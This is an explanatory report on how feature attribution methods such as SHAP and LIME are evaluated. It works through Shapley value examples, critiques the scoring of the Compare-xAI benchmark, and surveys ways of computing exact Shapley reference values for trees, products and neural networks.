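# Testing feature attributions with pattern-based assertions or exact Shapley reference values

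## Feature attributions and the missing answer key

A feature attribution gives each input of a machine-learning model a number for how much it contributed to a particular output. For example, a bank's model might estimate an applicant's probability of default from income, debts and age. A feature attribution divides that probability, or its distance from some reference level, among the three inputs. Researchers call the inputs "features" and the methods that produce attributions "explainers".

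A linear model hardly needs an explainer. Its output is a constant plus one term per feature, the feature's value times its coefficient, and each term can serve as that feature's contribution. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that this implicitly compares the feature's actual value with zero, which is often an arbitrary point on the scale. Neural networks and large collections of decision trees have no such terms, so explainers probe these models from outside or follow their internal calculations.

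Three explainers come up repeatedly in this report. LIME generates variations on the input, gives more weight to those close to the original, and fits a linear model to the explained model's outputs. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. Integrated Gradients moves in a straight line from a chosen reference input, called the baseline, to the actual input, and adds up how steeply the output responds to each feature along the way. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players.

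### Why explainers disagree

These methods can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) ran four explainers on a neural network's prediction that a patient had diabetes. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both gave blood glucose a positive score, meaning that the patient's value had pushed the output towards diabetes. But SHAP gave body mass index a negative score, while Integrated Gradients gave it a positive one.

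Such conflicts are common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explainers at work, and 21 of them had often run into some form of disagreement. The team then compared six explainers on several datasets, including COMPAS, which holds records of criminal defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending. For a neural network using the seven COMPAS features, 10 of the 15 pairs of explainers gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. Disagreement varied a good deal with the setting, though. On images divided into patches, the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, had a correlation of about 0.90.

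Part of the conflict is only a difference in units. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran KernelSHAP and LIME on the same 120 people from a census dataset to explain a model that predicts high income. The KernelSHAP scores were in units of probability and added up to the prediction minus an average prediction. The LIME scores, as Patel configured the method, were slopes that gave the change in probability per standard deviation of the feature, so a KernelSHAP score of 0.1 can't be meaningfully compared with a LIME score of 0.1. Both methods also rely on random sampling, so their scores change somewhat when they are rerun on the same input.

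Ranking the features removes the units, but the methods can still disagree. In a credit-risk study, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important features over the dataset as a whole, yet the feature that LIME ranked first was only eleventh under SHAP. The study argues that averaging the two lists doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the resulting order comes from how one rescales the scores, not from any consensus between the methods.

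Two attributions can also differ without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients attributes half of the output of 1 to each input. With a baseline of (1, 0), it attributes all of the output to the second input, since only that input differs from the baseline. Each attribution is correct for its baseline. The diabetes case could be similar, or one of the explainers could have misrepresented the network, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

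### Why an attribution usually has no label

A model's predictions are easier to check than its feature attributions. A developer sets aside patients doctors have already diagnosed, runs the model on their data and counts how often its predictions match the diagnoses. These diagnoses, called labels, exist independently of the model.

An attribution rarely has a comparable answer key. No one records next to the diagnosis that glucose contributed 0.31 to this network's output and body mass index contributed 0.08. A specialist couldn't supply those numbers from medical knowledge either, because the specialist knows how weight relates to diabetes in people, while the attribution describes what one network did with one patient's data. The network may have learned a relation that no doctor would endorse. Krishna and colleagues note that true feature importances are typically unavailable in the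 applications where people use explainers, and *XAI-Units* (2025), which presents a package of tests for explainers, reports that there is no consensus on the best way to evaluate them.

Without labels, researchers have often judged explanations by whether they look sensible. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed more than 300 papers that introduced explanation methods and found that one in three relied exclusively on anecdotal evidence, usually a few convincing examples. This approach can't distinguish a faulty explanation from a faulty model. If a model has learned something absurd from flawed data, a correct explanation of it will look absurd too, and an explainer that returned medically reasonable scores would be wrong.

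### The Shapley value

One response is to define the right answer mathematically. The definition starts with a value function, v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are known. A trained model normally needs a value for every feature, so the definition must also specify how to handle the missing ones. Two common methods are to fill in fixed values or to average the output over many possible values, and the choice affects the answer.

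Game theorists developed the rest of the machinery for a different problem. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. Knowing the profit for every possible group of employees, how much credit should each one receive? The Shapley value of an employee is the average amount by which profit rises when that person joins, taken over all the orders in which the staff could arrive. With features in place of employees and model output in place of profit, the Shapley value of feature i is

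φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where d is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution, the change in output when feature i joins the features in S. The first bracket is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the members of S come before feature i.

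Lloyd Shapley, who proposed the rule in 1953, justified it through four requirements. In the notation used here, with N for the full set of features, they are:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), the output with everything known minus the output with nothing known.
- Symmetry: if adding feature i to any set that lacks both i and j always has the same effect as adding feature j, then i and j receive equal attributions.
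- Dummy: if adding a feature never changes v, its attribution is zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

Shapley proved that the formula above is the only rule that satisfies all four requirements for every possible value function v. The requirements don't determine which v to use.

Symmetry will matter most in what follows, and it has to be assumed separately. When Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they characterised it through a different set of properties and stated that one of these, consistency, made symmetry redundant. (Consistency means that a feature's score never falls when its marginal contributions rise or stay the same.) Van Batenburg (2025) disproved the redundancy claim with a counterexample in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. Without symmetry, the Shapley value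 is not the only rule that satisfies the remaining properties.

### Cough and fever

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A model scores a patient's risk of a disease as 80 if the patient has both a cough and a fever, and 0 otherwise. The patient in the example has both, so the output is 80.

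Suppose the four combinations of symptoms are equally likely, and v averages the output over the unknown symptoms. With neither symptom known, one case in four gives 80 and the rest give 0, so v(∅) = 20. Once the cough is known, the patient has a fever half the time, so v({cough}) = 40. Likewise, v({fever}) = 40. With both known, v is 80. The attribution therefore has to divide 80 − 20 = 60 points between the two symptoms.

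Two features can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Cough adds | Fever adds |
|---|---|---|
| Cough, then fever | 40 − 20 = 20 | 80 − 40 = 40 |
| Fever, then cough | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 20 = 20 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |

The formula gives the same result. For the cough, the set S can be empty or contain only the fever, and each case has a weight of ½. The Shapley value is therefore ½ × 20 + ½ × 40 = 30. The two values sum to 60, as efficiency requires.

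The example also suggests why no other rule satisfies the axioms. The 60 points consist of 20 that appear as soon as the cough is known, 20 that appear as soon as the fever is known, and 20 that appear only when both are known. In the first component, the fever is a dummy, so by efficiency the cough gets all 20 points. The fever gets all 20 points of the second component for the same reason. In the third, the symptoms are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency each gets 10. By additivity, these shares can be summed, which gives each symptom 20 + 10 = 30 points. The general proof that Sarpong and Commey outline has the same structure, because any value function can be broken down into components of this type.

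A correct total doesn't guarantee correct attributions. The Saabas method, an older explainer for decision trees, follows the order in which the tree checks features and credits each feature with the change in average output after its check. The tree in this example checks fever first, so fever receives 40 − 20 = 20 and cough receives 80 − 40 = 40. These scores add up to 60, as the Shapley values do, but the difference between them comes entirely from the order of the checks. A tree that checked cough first would compute the same function, and the scores would be reversed.

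### Demanding the numbers, or only the pattern

We can use this example to test an explainer in two ways. The first is to measure how far the explainer's output is from an exact reference, a full set of attributions taken as correct, which here is (30, 30). The second is to check a pattern-based assertion, a condition on the attributions that specifies no values. Here, the condition is that the two numbers are equal. *Compare-xAI*, a benchmark for explainers by Belaid, Hüllermeier and colleagues, draws the same distinction and accepts only tests that check patterns.

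The Saabas scores of 20 and 40 fail both tests, but a LIME-style explainer passes one and fails the other. Fitting a straight-line model to the four symptom combinations, with equal weight on each, gives a slope of 40 for cough and 40 for fever. The slopes are equal, so they satisfy the assertion, but each is 10 points from the exact reference. Whether that counts as an error depends on what the explainer was supposed to compute. If someone presents the slopes as a division of the 60 points, they are wrong, since they add up to 80. If they are only meant to describe the best-fitting line, they are correct, and the reference of (30, 30) is for a different quantity.

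A pattern-based assertion is useful mainly because it can apply to explainers whose scores have different units and aims. Practitioners already compare explanations in a similar way. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 24 considered the raw scores of different methods not directly comparable, and they looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. However, the assertion is easy to satisfy, since an explainer that returned (0, 0) for every patient would pass.

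A test of equality therefore doesn't need exact ground truth, but someone still has to decide in advance that cough and fever deserve the same score. In the last step of Belaid and colleagues' protocol, the explanation "is compared to the correct answer", which here is that the two scores are equal.

The model's formula only partly justifies that expectation. Suppose that the model is unchanged, but three quarters of patients have a fever and half have a cough, independently of each other. Now v(∅) is 30, v({cough}) is 60 and v({fever}) is 40, so the Shapley values become 35 for the cough and 15 for the fever. The model still treats the symptoms identically, but learning of the cough, the rarer symptom, shifts the average output more. A test that required equal attributions would fail an explainer that had calculated the Shapley values correctly. Whoever writes the test has to know that the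 assertion in the original example is sound for Shapley values because the four combinations were equally likely.

People's intuitions only partly support the expectation of equality. Lundberg and colleagues showed the original tree to 34 people recruited online, told them that a patient's risk had risen from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split. A smaller group gave more to fever, the first question in the tree, and an even smaller group gave more to cough. For those who preferred an unequal split, an explainer that returned (30, 30) would be wrong, but both tests would pass it.

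## How a pattern-based test is built and scored

Compare-xAI turns the cough-and-fever example into an automatic test that can be run on many explainers. Belaid and colleagues posted the benchmark as a preprint in 2022 and published a revised version in 2023. The preprint covers more than 16 explainers and 22 tests. Some tests count twice because they check both the explanation of a single prediction and the importance of each feature over the whole dataset. An appendix describes eight tests in enough detail to follow them from the model to the score.

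Belaid and colleagues call these functional tests, a term from software engineering. A functional test runs a complete program and checks whether the output meets a user's requirement, without looking at the code. In Compare-xAI the program is the explainer, and each test consists of a dataset, a model and an assertion. The software trains the model, runs the explainer on it, compares the explanation with the assertion and returns a score between 0 and 1. (The first version of the preprint, *Do We Need Another Explainable AI Method?* (2022), used the term "unit tests", as *XAI-Units* later did. In software, a unit test normally checks one internal component, so "functional" fits better here.)

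A functional test checks only the explainer's output, so the same test works for SHAP, LIME or any other method that gives each feature a score. However, a failure doesn't show which part of the explainer went wrong. Small models partly make up for this. Many of the tests use synthetic data with two or three features, so a person can work out on paper what the model does and where an explainer goes wrong. Belaid and colleagues contrast these small tests with "portability tests", which run an explainer on a realistic model with noise, correlated features and large inputs all at once. Portability tests can show that a method is widely usable, but two explainers may fail the same one for different reasons.

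### Which tests qualify

Compare-xAI contains only tests from earlier papers, because other researchers have already discussed and criticised them. Researchers often publish such tests alongside a new explainer to show what older explainers get wrong. Lundberg and colleagues, for instance, used the cough-and-fever example to show the advantage of SHAP over the Saabas method. A benchmark assembled from these tests will therefore tend to cover the known weaknesses of older methods and miss any that have yet to be discovered in newer ones.

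Each test also has to target a single requirement, so that one defect doesn't make an explainer fail several tests. In one example from the earlier literature, some explainers give a score to a feature the model ignores. In another, the explanation of the sum of two models isn't the sum of their separate explanations. Belaid and colleagues trace both failures to how these explainers respond to the data distribution, so they keep only the example with the ignored feature.

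The most important rule is "no exact ground truth explanation". The expected result of a test has to be a pattern, for example that one feature has the highest score, that its score is negative or that it equals another feature's score. It can't be a full list of numbers, which excludes measures such as GT-Shapley, from another benchmark, xAI-Bench, where the expected result is the set of Shapley values. Belaid and colleagues want to compare explainers that take different approaches, including those, like LIME, that don't aim at Shapley values.

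Patterns work across methods because multiplying all of an explainer's scores by the same positive number preserves the order of the features, as well as any ties, signs and zeros. A change of units therefore can't turn a pass into a fail, but it would change the scores' distance from an exact reference.

Belaid and colleagues also exclude debatable tests, where two opposite explanations could both be correct for the same model and data. Their example is the dispute over the causal interpretation of SHAP values. The rule is hard to apply consistently, though. Two of the benchmark's own tests come from the paper they cite for this dispute. These tests require equal scores for two features when the data are unevenly distributed or statistically dependent, and whether an explainer passes can depend on its value function. The symmetry test avoids this problem by making the combinations of symptoms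 equally common.

### Symmetry and unequal importance

The symmetry test uses the original cough-and-fever model. The software generates 20,000 synthetic patients and trains XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees, to reproduce the model's formula. The assertion is that the explainer gives the two symptoms equal scores. It gets 1 if they are equal and 0 if they differ by more than one unit.

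Some tolerance is necessary because the trained trees only approximate the formula and some explainers rely on random sampling. A tolerance of one unit is strict when there are 60 points to divide, but it ties the test to a particular scale, which the use of patterns was supposed to avoid. If an explainer reported each feature's share of the total, the Saabas scores of 20 and 40 would become 0.33 and 0.67. Their difference would be well within one unit, although one symptom would still get twice as much credit as the other. A tolerance defined as a percentage of the total would give the same result on both scales.

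On the original scale, the Saabas method fails the test. It assigns each symptom the change in average output at its split, so the scores for fever and cough differ by 20 times the tolerance.

The error grows with the depth of the tree. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues showed in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) that when a model's output depends on several conditions all being met, the Saabas method gives splits near the top of the tree much less credit than those near the bottom. For example, if a model outputs 80 when three independent symptoms are all present and 0 otherwise, and each symptom is present half the time, the average output along the path rises from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. The Saabas scores are the increases at each split, 10, 20 and 40, while the Shapley value of each symptom is 70/3, or about 23.3. With five symptoms, the Saabas scores range from 2.5 at the top to 40 at the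 bottom, while each Shapley value is 15.5.

An explainer could pass the symmetry test by giving every feature the same score, so Compare-xAI pairs it with a test of unequal importance. The model is the same except that a cough now adds 10 points. It outputs 90 for a patient with both symptoms, 10 for a patient with only a cough and 0 for the rest. The assertion is that cough ranks above fever, both over the whole dataset and for the patient with both symptoms. An explainer gets 1 if cough ranks higher and 0 otherwise.

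The Saabas method can fail this test too. The average output is now (0 + 0 + 10 + 90)/4 = 25. Cough has the larger effect, so the tree in Lundberg and colleagues' example splits on it first. Among patients with a cough, the average is (10 + 90)/2 = 50, so cough gets 50 − 25 = 25. Fever then raises the output from 50 to 90, so it gets 40, a higher score than cough despite its smaller effect.

To find the Shapley values, we also need the opposite order, where fever comes first. The average among patients with a fever is (0 + 90)/2 = 45, so fever adds 45 − 25 = 20 and cough adds 90 − 45 = 45. Averaging over the two orders gives (25 + 45)/2 = 35 for cough and (40 + 20)/2 = 30 for fever. The table compares these values with the Saabas scores and the slopes of a LIME-style linear fit.

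| Method | Cough | Fever | Does cough rank higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 35 | 30 | Yes |
| Slopes of the linear fit | 50 | 40 | Yes |
| Saabas, cough split first | 25 | 40 | No |

The linear fit passes, even though its scores are 15 and 10 points away from the Shapley values. Belaid and colleagues wanted to allow scores like these slopes, which correctly show that the model responds more strongly to a cough. Compared with an exact reference of (35, 30), the slopes would be wrong by a total of 25 points. The Saabas scores would be closer, at 20 points, although they reverse the order.

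Between the first model and the second, the effect of a cough increased, but its Saabas score fell from 40 to 25, which Lundberg and colleagues present as a violation of consistency. Neither test checks for this violation directly, and the benchmark's test detects it only through its effect on the ranking within one model. If the second tree had split on fever first, the Saabas scores would have been 20 for fever and 45 for cough, and the method would have passed.

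The Saabas scores have the correct total here too, so checking the total wouldn't catch the error. The documentation for the SHAP software library describes a built-in check of the total that is on by default. This check is also a pattern-based assertion, and it is useful for finding programming errors.

The two-symptom tests prove that the defect exists, but they can't show how often it would mislead someone using a large model. A large, varied collection of trees splits on features in many different orders, which can narrow the gap between Saabas scores and Shapley values. Lundberg and colleagues note that the two methods give the same scores with binary features and infinitely many random, fully grown trees. *Data-driven advice for interpreting local and global model predictions in bioinformatics problems* (2021) compared them on 164 public classification problems and found very similar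 scores and rankings for random forests and boosted trees. SHAP's library still offers the Saabas method as a fast approximation, with a warning that it gives too much weight to lower splits.

### Rankings, zeros and a manipulated model

Another test uses three features and the formula "A and (B or C)". The model's output is 1 if A is present with at least one of the other two. Belaid and colleagues train XGBoost on 20,000 synthetic examples and require the explainer to give A the highest score, since the output can't be 1 without it. They consider this a baseline test that every explainer should pass.

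The margin is wide, at least for Shapley values. Suppose all eight combinations are equally likely and the explained example has all three features. The average output is 3/8 when nothing is known, and it rises to 3/4 when only A is known but to 1/2 when only B or only C is known. Averaging over all six orders gives A a Shapley value of 11/24 (about 0.46) and B and C 1/12 each (about 0.08). An explainer's values could therefore be far off and still rank A first.

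This test gives an explainer 1 point if it ranks A first, 0.5 if it ranks A second and 0 if it ranks A last. The preprint also gives a formula, 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of features ranked above A, but it doesn't match these scores. The formula gives 0 when one feature is above A and 0.5 when two are, so an explainer would score higher for ranking A last than for ranking it second. Subtracting half a point for each feature ranked above A would produce the intended scores. Even with those scores, an explainer that ordered the features at random would average 0.5.

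To test dummy features, the benchmark uses a model with an extra input, B, that doesn't affect the output. The test uses 20,000 synthetic examples, and an explainer scores 1 if it assigns B an attribution of zero. Although zero is an exact number, the assertion still counts as a pattern because it fixes the attribution of only one feature. Some versions of SHAP fail this test by design, because their value function can give credit to a feature that the model never uses.

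As written, the rule has no tolerance, which would heavily penalize methods that estimate their scores by sampling. Yet LIME averages 98.5% in the category that contains this test. An all-or-nothing rule could hardly produce that average from so few tests, so the software probably gives partial credit for scores close to zero.

A larger test of the same idea uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. Pixels near the edges are black in every image, so they can't help tell the digits apart. Belaid and colleagues train a neural network on the images and have the explainer rate the importance of every pixel. The score is the proportion of these constant pixels that the explainer identifies as dummies.

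The test's stated aim is to check that the important pixels lie only in the centre, but the score covers only the constant pixels. An explainer that rated every pixel as unimportant would therefore get a perfect score. Adding a second score for the pixels that affect the output would fix this.

The network can also remain sensitive to the constant pixels after training. When black is encoded as zero, a pixel that is always black has no effect on the output during training, so its weights stay at their random starting values unless the developer adds a penalty that shrinks them. If an explainer replaced the black pixel with a grey one, the network's output could change. The pixel is a dummy for the images in the dataset but perhaps not for every possible image, so an explainer that uses artificial images could fail the test even though it describes the network accurately.

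The benchmark also includes a model designed to mislead explainers. Many explainers alter a record, query the model on the resulting artificial records, and observe how the output changes. The manipulated model uses race on genuine records from the COMPAS criminal-justice dataset but behaves fairly on artificial ones. The assertion is that race should still rank as the most important feature. An explainer gets 1 if race ranks first, and its score falls as race moves down the ranking.

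Elsewhere in the preprint, Belaid and colleagues describe this kind of test more loosely, expecting manipulation not to change an explainer's ranking, whatever that ranking is. The scoring rule is stricter because someone has decided in advance that race should rank first. That is reasonable when the test's designer has built the bias into the model, but it requires knowing more about the right answer than comparing rankings before and after the manipulation does.

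### From test scores to a single number

Belaid and colleagues average the test results within each of five categories, then average the category scores. Fidelity includes tests such as symmetry and unequal importance, fragility covers deliberate manipulation, and stability covers small changes in the data or model. Simplicity includes the dummy-feature test, and the stress category covers large inputs such as MNIST images. They call the final average the "comprehensibility score", reasoning that every failed test means extra work for a user who wants a correct interpretation, such as rerunning the explainer or checking the data. No users took part, so the score doesn't measure how well anyone understood an explanation.

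The table gives the preprint's percentages for seven methods, and averages recalculated from the category scores. TreeSHAP is a version of SHAP for tree-based models, and MAPLE combines local linear models with collections of decision trees. The random method gives features arbitrary scores as a baseline. A dash means there is no score for the category.

| Explainer | Fidelity | Fragility | Stability | Simplicity | Stress | Reported average | Recalculated average |
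|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 89.0 | 0 | 99.7 | 98.5 | 40.9 | 82.0 | 65.6 |
| KernelSHAP | 100.0 | 11.1 | 85.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 79.3 | 79.3 |
| TreeSHAP | 64.0 | – | 84.3 | – | – | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Exact Shapley values | 100.0 | 11.1 | 84.3 | 100.0 | – | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| Saabas | 60.0 | – | 50.6 | – | – | 55.1 | 55.3 |
| MAPLE | 60.0 | 11.1 | 100.0 | 0 | 25.5 | 49.2 | 39.3 |
| Random | 12.9 | 50.0 | 30.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 31.7 | 25.4 |

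LIME has the highest reported average, but only because the calculation leaves out its zero for fragility. Its five category scores add up to 328.1. Dividing by five gives 65.6, while the reported 82.0 comes from dividing by four. The averages for MAPLE and the random method also leave out a zero, in both cases for simplicity. The software may have treated zeros as missing scores. With the zeros included, LIME falls from first to eighth among the 12 methods in the preprint's full table, and KernelSHAP moves into first.

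Leaving zeros out of the average can also reward an explainer for scoring worse. If LIME had scored 11.1 instead of zero on fragility, as KernelSHAP did, that category would have counted and LIME's average would have dropped from 82.0 to 67.8. The reported comparison between the two methods is also unfair, because only KernelSHAP's average includes fragility. On the four categories that LIME's average covers, KernelSHAP averages 96.4.

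Some methods have no score at all in some categories. The dummy-feature, MNIST and manipulation tests use models that aren't tree-based, so TreeSHAP and Saabas can't run on them. The exact Shapley method appears to lack a stress score, which is understandable because an MNIST image has 784 pixels and the formula requires an output for every possible subset of them. On the tests it completed, it took an average of 831 seconds per test.

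Exact Shapley values score 5.4 points less than KernelSHAP, which only estimates them, mainly because KernelSHAP's average includes a perfect score for stress, a category the exact method isn't scored on. On the four categories they share, KernelSHAP averages 74.2 and the exact method 73.9. The reported average is also slightly higher for TreeSHAP, which isn't scored on fragility, where the exact method does poorly. On fidelity and stability, the only categories TreeSHAP is scored on, the exact method averages about 92 and TreeSHAP 74.

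Explainers may also complete different tests within a category. The preprint lists a faster approximation of TreeSHAP with a fidelity of 100% over seven completed tests, compared with 64% over eleven for TreeSHAP. It would be surprising if the approximation described the same models more accurately, so the two probably didn't complete the same tests. A fair ranking would use only tests that every ranked explainer completed.

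Weighting the categories equally also gives some tests a lot of influence. The preprint lists six kinds of test under fidelity but only one under fragility, so the one test on the manipulated model can determine a fifth of an explainer's total score. The random method scored 50.0 on that test, higher than any actual explainer in the table, because a random ranking sometimes puts race near the top.

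Belaid and colleagues present these figures as a sample and don't discuss individual scores. They report that no explainer passed every test and that half had totals between 70 and 85, a range narrower than the 16.4 points that LIME gained from the missing zero. They count a score below 0.05 as a failure and a score from 0.05 up to 0.95 as a partial failure. The median share of tests per explainer was 17.6% for failures and 38.7% for partial failures, so the rules for partial credit have a large effect on the totals. Someone choosing an explainer would learn more from the individual test results, which the benchmark's website also provides, than from the totals.

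### One run with default settings

Compare-xAI runs each test once, without fixing the random seed, and leaves every explainer on its default settings. Belaid and colleagues did this to imitate a data scientist who installs an explainer, runs it and trusts the result. They argue that the models learn the intended pattern whatever the seed, and that averaging over many tests keeps the overall scores stable.

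That argument is weaker for individual tests, which are the most informative part of the benchmark. Consider an explainer that is correct on average in the symmetry test, but whose two scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit. The scores would differ by more than one unit in about 48% of runs, and the explainer would get zero in each of them. With a standard deviation of 0.3 units, this would happen in only about 2% of runs. A reader can't tell from a single result whether an explainer is noisy or consistently wrong, like the Saabas method. The difference matters because averaging repeated runs reduces noise but not systematic error.

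The preprint gives no error bars. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026), who evaluated five explainers with xAI-Bench, concluded that a robust evaluation requires repeating the tests with several seeds. Their tests compared explanations with reference values, but random error affects a pass-or-fail result at least as much as it affects a measured distance. For a pattern-based test, one could report the proportion of runs in which the assertion held.

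Default settings are better justified because many people use them. About half of the explainers in the benchmark have at least one setting that can be switched on or off, and Belaid and colleagues acknowledge that tuning would change some results. But defaults can change between software versions, so a score obtained with them applies to a particular version. For example, version 0.47 of the SHAP library changed how TreeSHAP handles missing features by default. TreeSHAP now uses one of two methods, depending on whether the user supplies background data. The two methods use different value functions, so the same code could give a different explanation after an update.

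### The published version

Belaid and colleagues presented the revised benchmark at a conference in Lisbon in July 2023. The published version reports results for 13 explainers on 11 tests. It drops the simplicity category, leaving four, and puts the dummy-feature test under fidelity, where it shares the category's weight with other tests instead of making up a category of its own. It also adds a test with perfectly correlated features. The preprint's averages therefore don't apply to the published benchmark, even after correcting for the missing zeros.

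The preprint describes Compare-xAI as a dynamic benchmark that would keep re-evaluating explainers as their software changed. According to Good First Issue's listing for *Karim-53/Compare-xAI*, its code was last updated on 19 January 2024.

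## How exact Shapley reference values are computed

Compare-xAI leaves out tests that require a full set of correct values. Benchmarks that use such tests have to compute the values first, and the direct method soon requires too much computation as the number of features grows. The Shapley formula uses v(S) for every set S of known features, called a coalition, and d features have 2^d coalitions. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions and 20 have 1,048,576.

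A single v(S) can also take many runs of the model. A common method takes a sample of records, called the background data, fills in the unknown features from each record in turn, and averages the model's outputs. With 100 background records, explaining one prediction of a 20-feature model by brute force takes about 105 million model runs, and each additional feature doubles that number.

Exact computation can run out of memory before it becomes too slow. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) applied the SHAP library's exact method, which evaluates every coalition, to neural networks trained on standard tabular datasets. It took 4 and 9 seconds on the two smallest, but beyond 2^20 coalitions it ran out of memory on their 48-gigabyte graphics processor. Processing the coalitions in batches could allow somewhat more features, but each extra feature would still double the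 running time.

### What "exact" covers

An exact reference is exact only for a specific model, input, value function and background sample. The background sample is easy to overlook. In the original cough-and-fever example, the four combinations of symptoms are equally common in the population, but a background sample of ten patients might contain three with both symptoms, three with only a cough, two with only a fever and two with neither. With that sample, v(∅) is 24, v({cough}) is 40 and v({fever}) is 48, so the Shapley values are 24 for the cough and 32 for the fever.

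Those numbers are calculated correctly, but the values for the whole population are 30 and 30. An explainer that used the whole population would therefore appear to be wrong by 6 points on one symptom and 2 on the other. A fair comparison uses the same background data for both the explainer and the reference. In the benchmarks described below, the background ranges from one averaged record to 100 real records.

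### Models with a formula

Linear models need no enumeration. Suppose that v fills in unknown features from the background data without regard to the known ones, which makes it a marginal value function. Learning feature i then replaces its background average with its actual value, and the output changes by

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)

where wᵢ is the feature's coefficient, xᵢ its value and x̄ᵢ its average. The change is the same whatever else is known, so it is also the average over all orders.

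A second formula applies to sums of unanimity games. A unanimity game pays out a fixed amount if every member of a particular group is present, and nothing otherwise. By symmetry and efficiency, the members share the amount equally. If v is a sum of such games, with amount α_T for group T, additivity gives

φᵢ = Σ α_T / |T|

where the sum runs over the groups that contain feature i. The earlier breakdown of the 60 cough-and-fever points into three parts of 20 is a sum of this kind.

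For an arbitrary value function, the sum may need up to 2^d terms, and finding those terms generally requires all the values of v. The formula is most useful to benchmark designers who choose the amounts themselves, because they can create a game with hundreds of features and immediately know its Shapley values. However, such a game may not resemble the behavior of any trained model.

### Decision trees and products

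For a decision tree, a program can treat each leaf separately and add up the results. Only the features on the path to a leaf affect whether an input reaches it. If the path checks five different features, all other features are dummies for that leaf, even if the dataset has thousands. TreeSHAP uses this structure, and its running time grows with the number of leaves and the square of the number of features on a path. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that TreeSHAP took 169 milliseconds per input on forests with 100,000 leaves and ten features.

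Mohammadi and colleagues extend the idea to any value function that is a product with one factor for each known feature. The cough-and-fever tree has this form because v is 20 when nothing is known and doubles for each known symptom.

In general, let c be the value with nothing known and uⱼ the factor for feature j. To find the Shapley value of feature i, imagine that each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. If feature i arrives at time t, each other feature has already arrived with probability t, so its expected factor is 1 − t + t·uⱼ. The arrivals are independent, which means that the expected product is the product of these expected factors. Feature i multiplies the result by uᵢ when it arrives, and averaging its contribution over all arrival times gives

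φᵢ = c (uᵢ − 1) ∫₀¹ ∏ (1 − t + t·uⱼ) dt

with the product taken over every feature j other than i. For the cough, this is 20 × ∫(1 + t) dt = 20 × 1.5 = 30.

The sum over coalitions is now a single integral of a polynomial in t of degree at most d − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, computes this integral exactly as a weighted sum of the polynomial's values at d/2 points, rounded up. With three symptoms that must all be present, the integral is 10 × ∫(1 + t)² dt, or 70/3. Using one point, t = ½, gives 22.5, which is slightly too low, while using two points gives exactly 70/3.

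Fewer points are often enough if a small error is acceptable. Before it starts, QuadraSHAP uses the factors to calculate how many points will guarantee an error below a chosen tolerance. The largest test used a Cox model, a type of survival model in which each feature multiplies a patient's risk. Its 396,065 features were DNA methylation measurements from patients with brain tumours. The number of coalitions that brute force would have to evaluate has more than 119,000 digits. The full calculation used 198,033 points and took 311 seconds per patient on a graphics processor. With a tolerance of one millionth, it needed only 41 to 53 points and took 0.36 seconds. Both runs used 30 background patients.

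The guarantee covers only the error from using too few points, not rounding error or the difference between 30 patients and the population they came from. The method also requires an output that is a product or a sum of products. For logistic regression, that output is the odds (the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen). Calculating exact Shapley values for the probability itself is intractable in general, and a reference for the odds can't serve as the correct answer for an explainer of probabilities.

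### Bounds for neural networks

Ordinary neural networks have no such formula. For these, Boetius and colleagues developed VeriSHAP, which calculates lower and upper bounds for each Shapley value and tightens them until they meet. It uses methods from neural network verification, which prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range.

For one feature, the algorithm works as follows:

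1. Put all coalitions of the other features into one group.
2. Calculate limits on how much the feature can add to any coalition in the group, without going through them individually.
3. Choose another feature and split the group into the coalitions that contain it and those that don't.
4. Calculate new limits for each half, multiply them by that half's share of the weight in the Shapley formula, and add them up.
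5. Keep splitting until the bounds are close enough or meet.

Fever is the only feature other than the cough. A cough adds 20 points without a known fever and 40 with one, so the tightest possible first bounds are 20 and 40. Splitting on fever leaves two groups, each with one coalition and a weight of ½, so both bounds become 30.

The method saves time when it can resolve a large group of coalitions at once. In a linear model, a feature adds the same amount to every coalition, so the bounds meet at the first step. A network with the ReLU activation function consists of many linear pieces, and the algorithm can stop splitting a group once all its coalitions fall within one piece. On a mushroom dataset, VeriSHAP needed 25 seconds for a ReLU network but 670 seconds for one with the curved tanh function.

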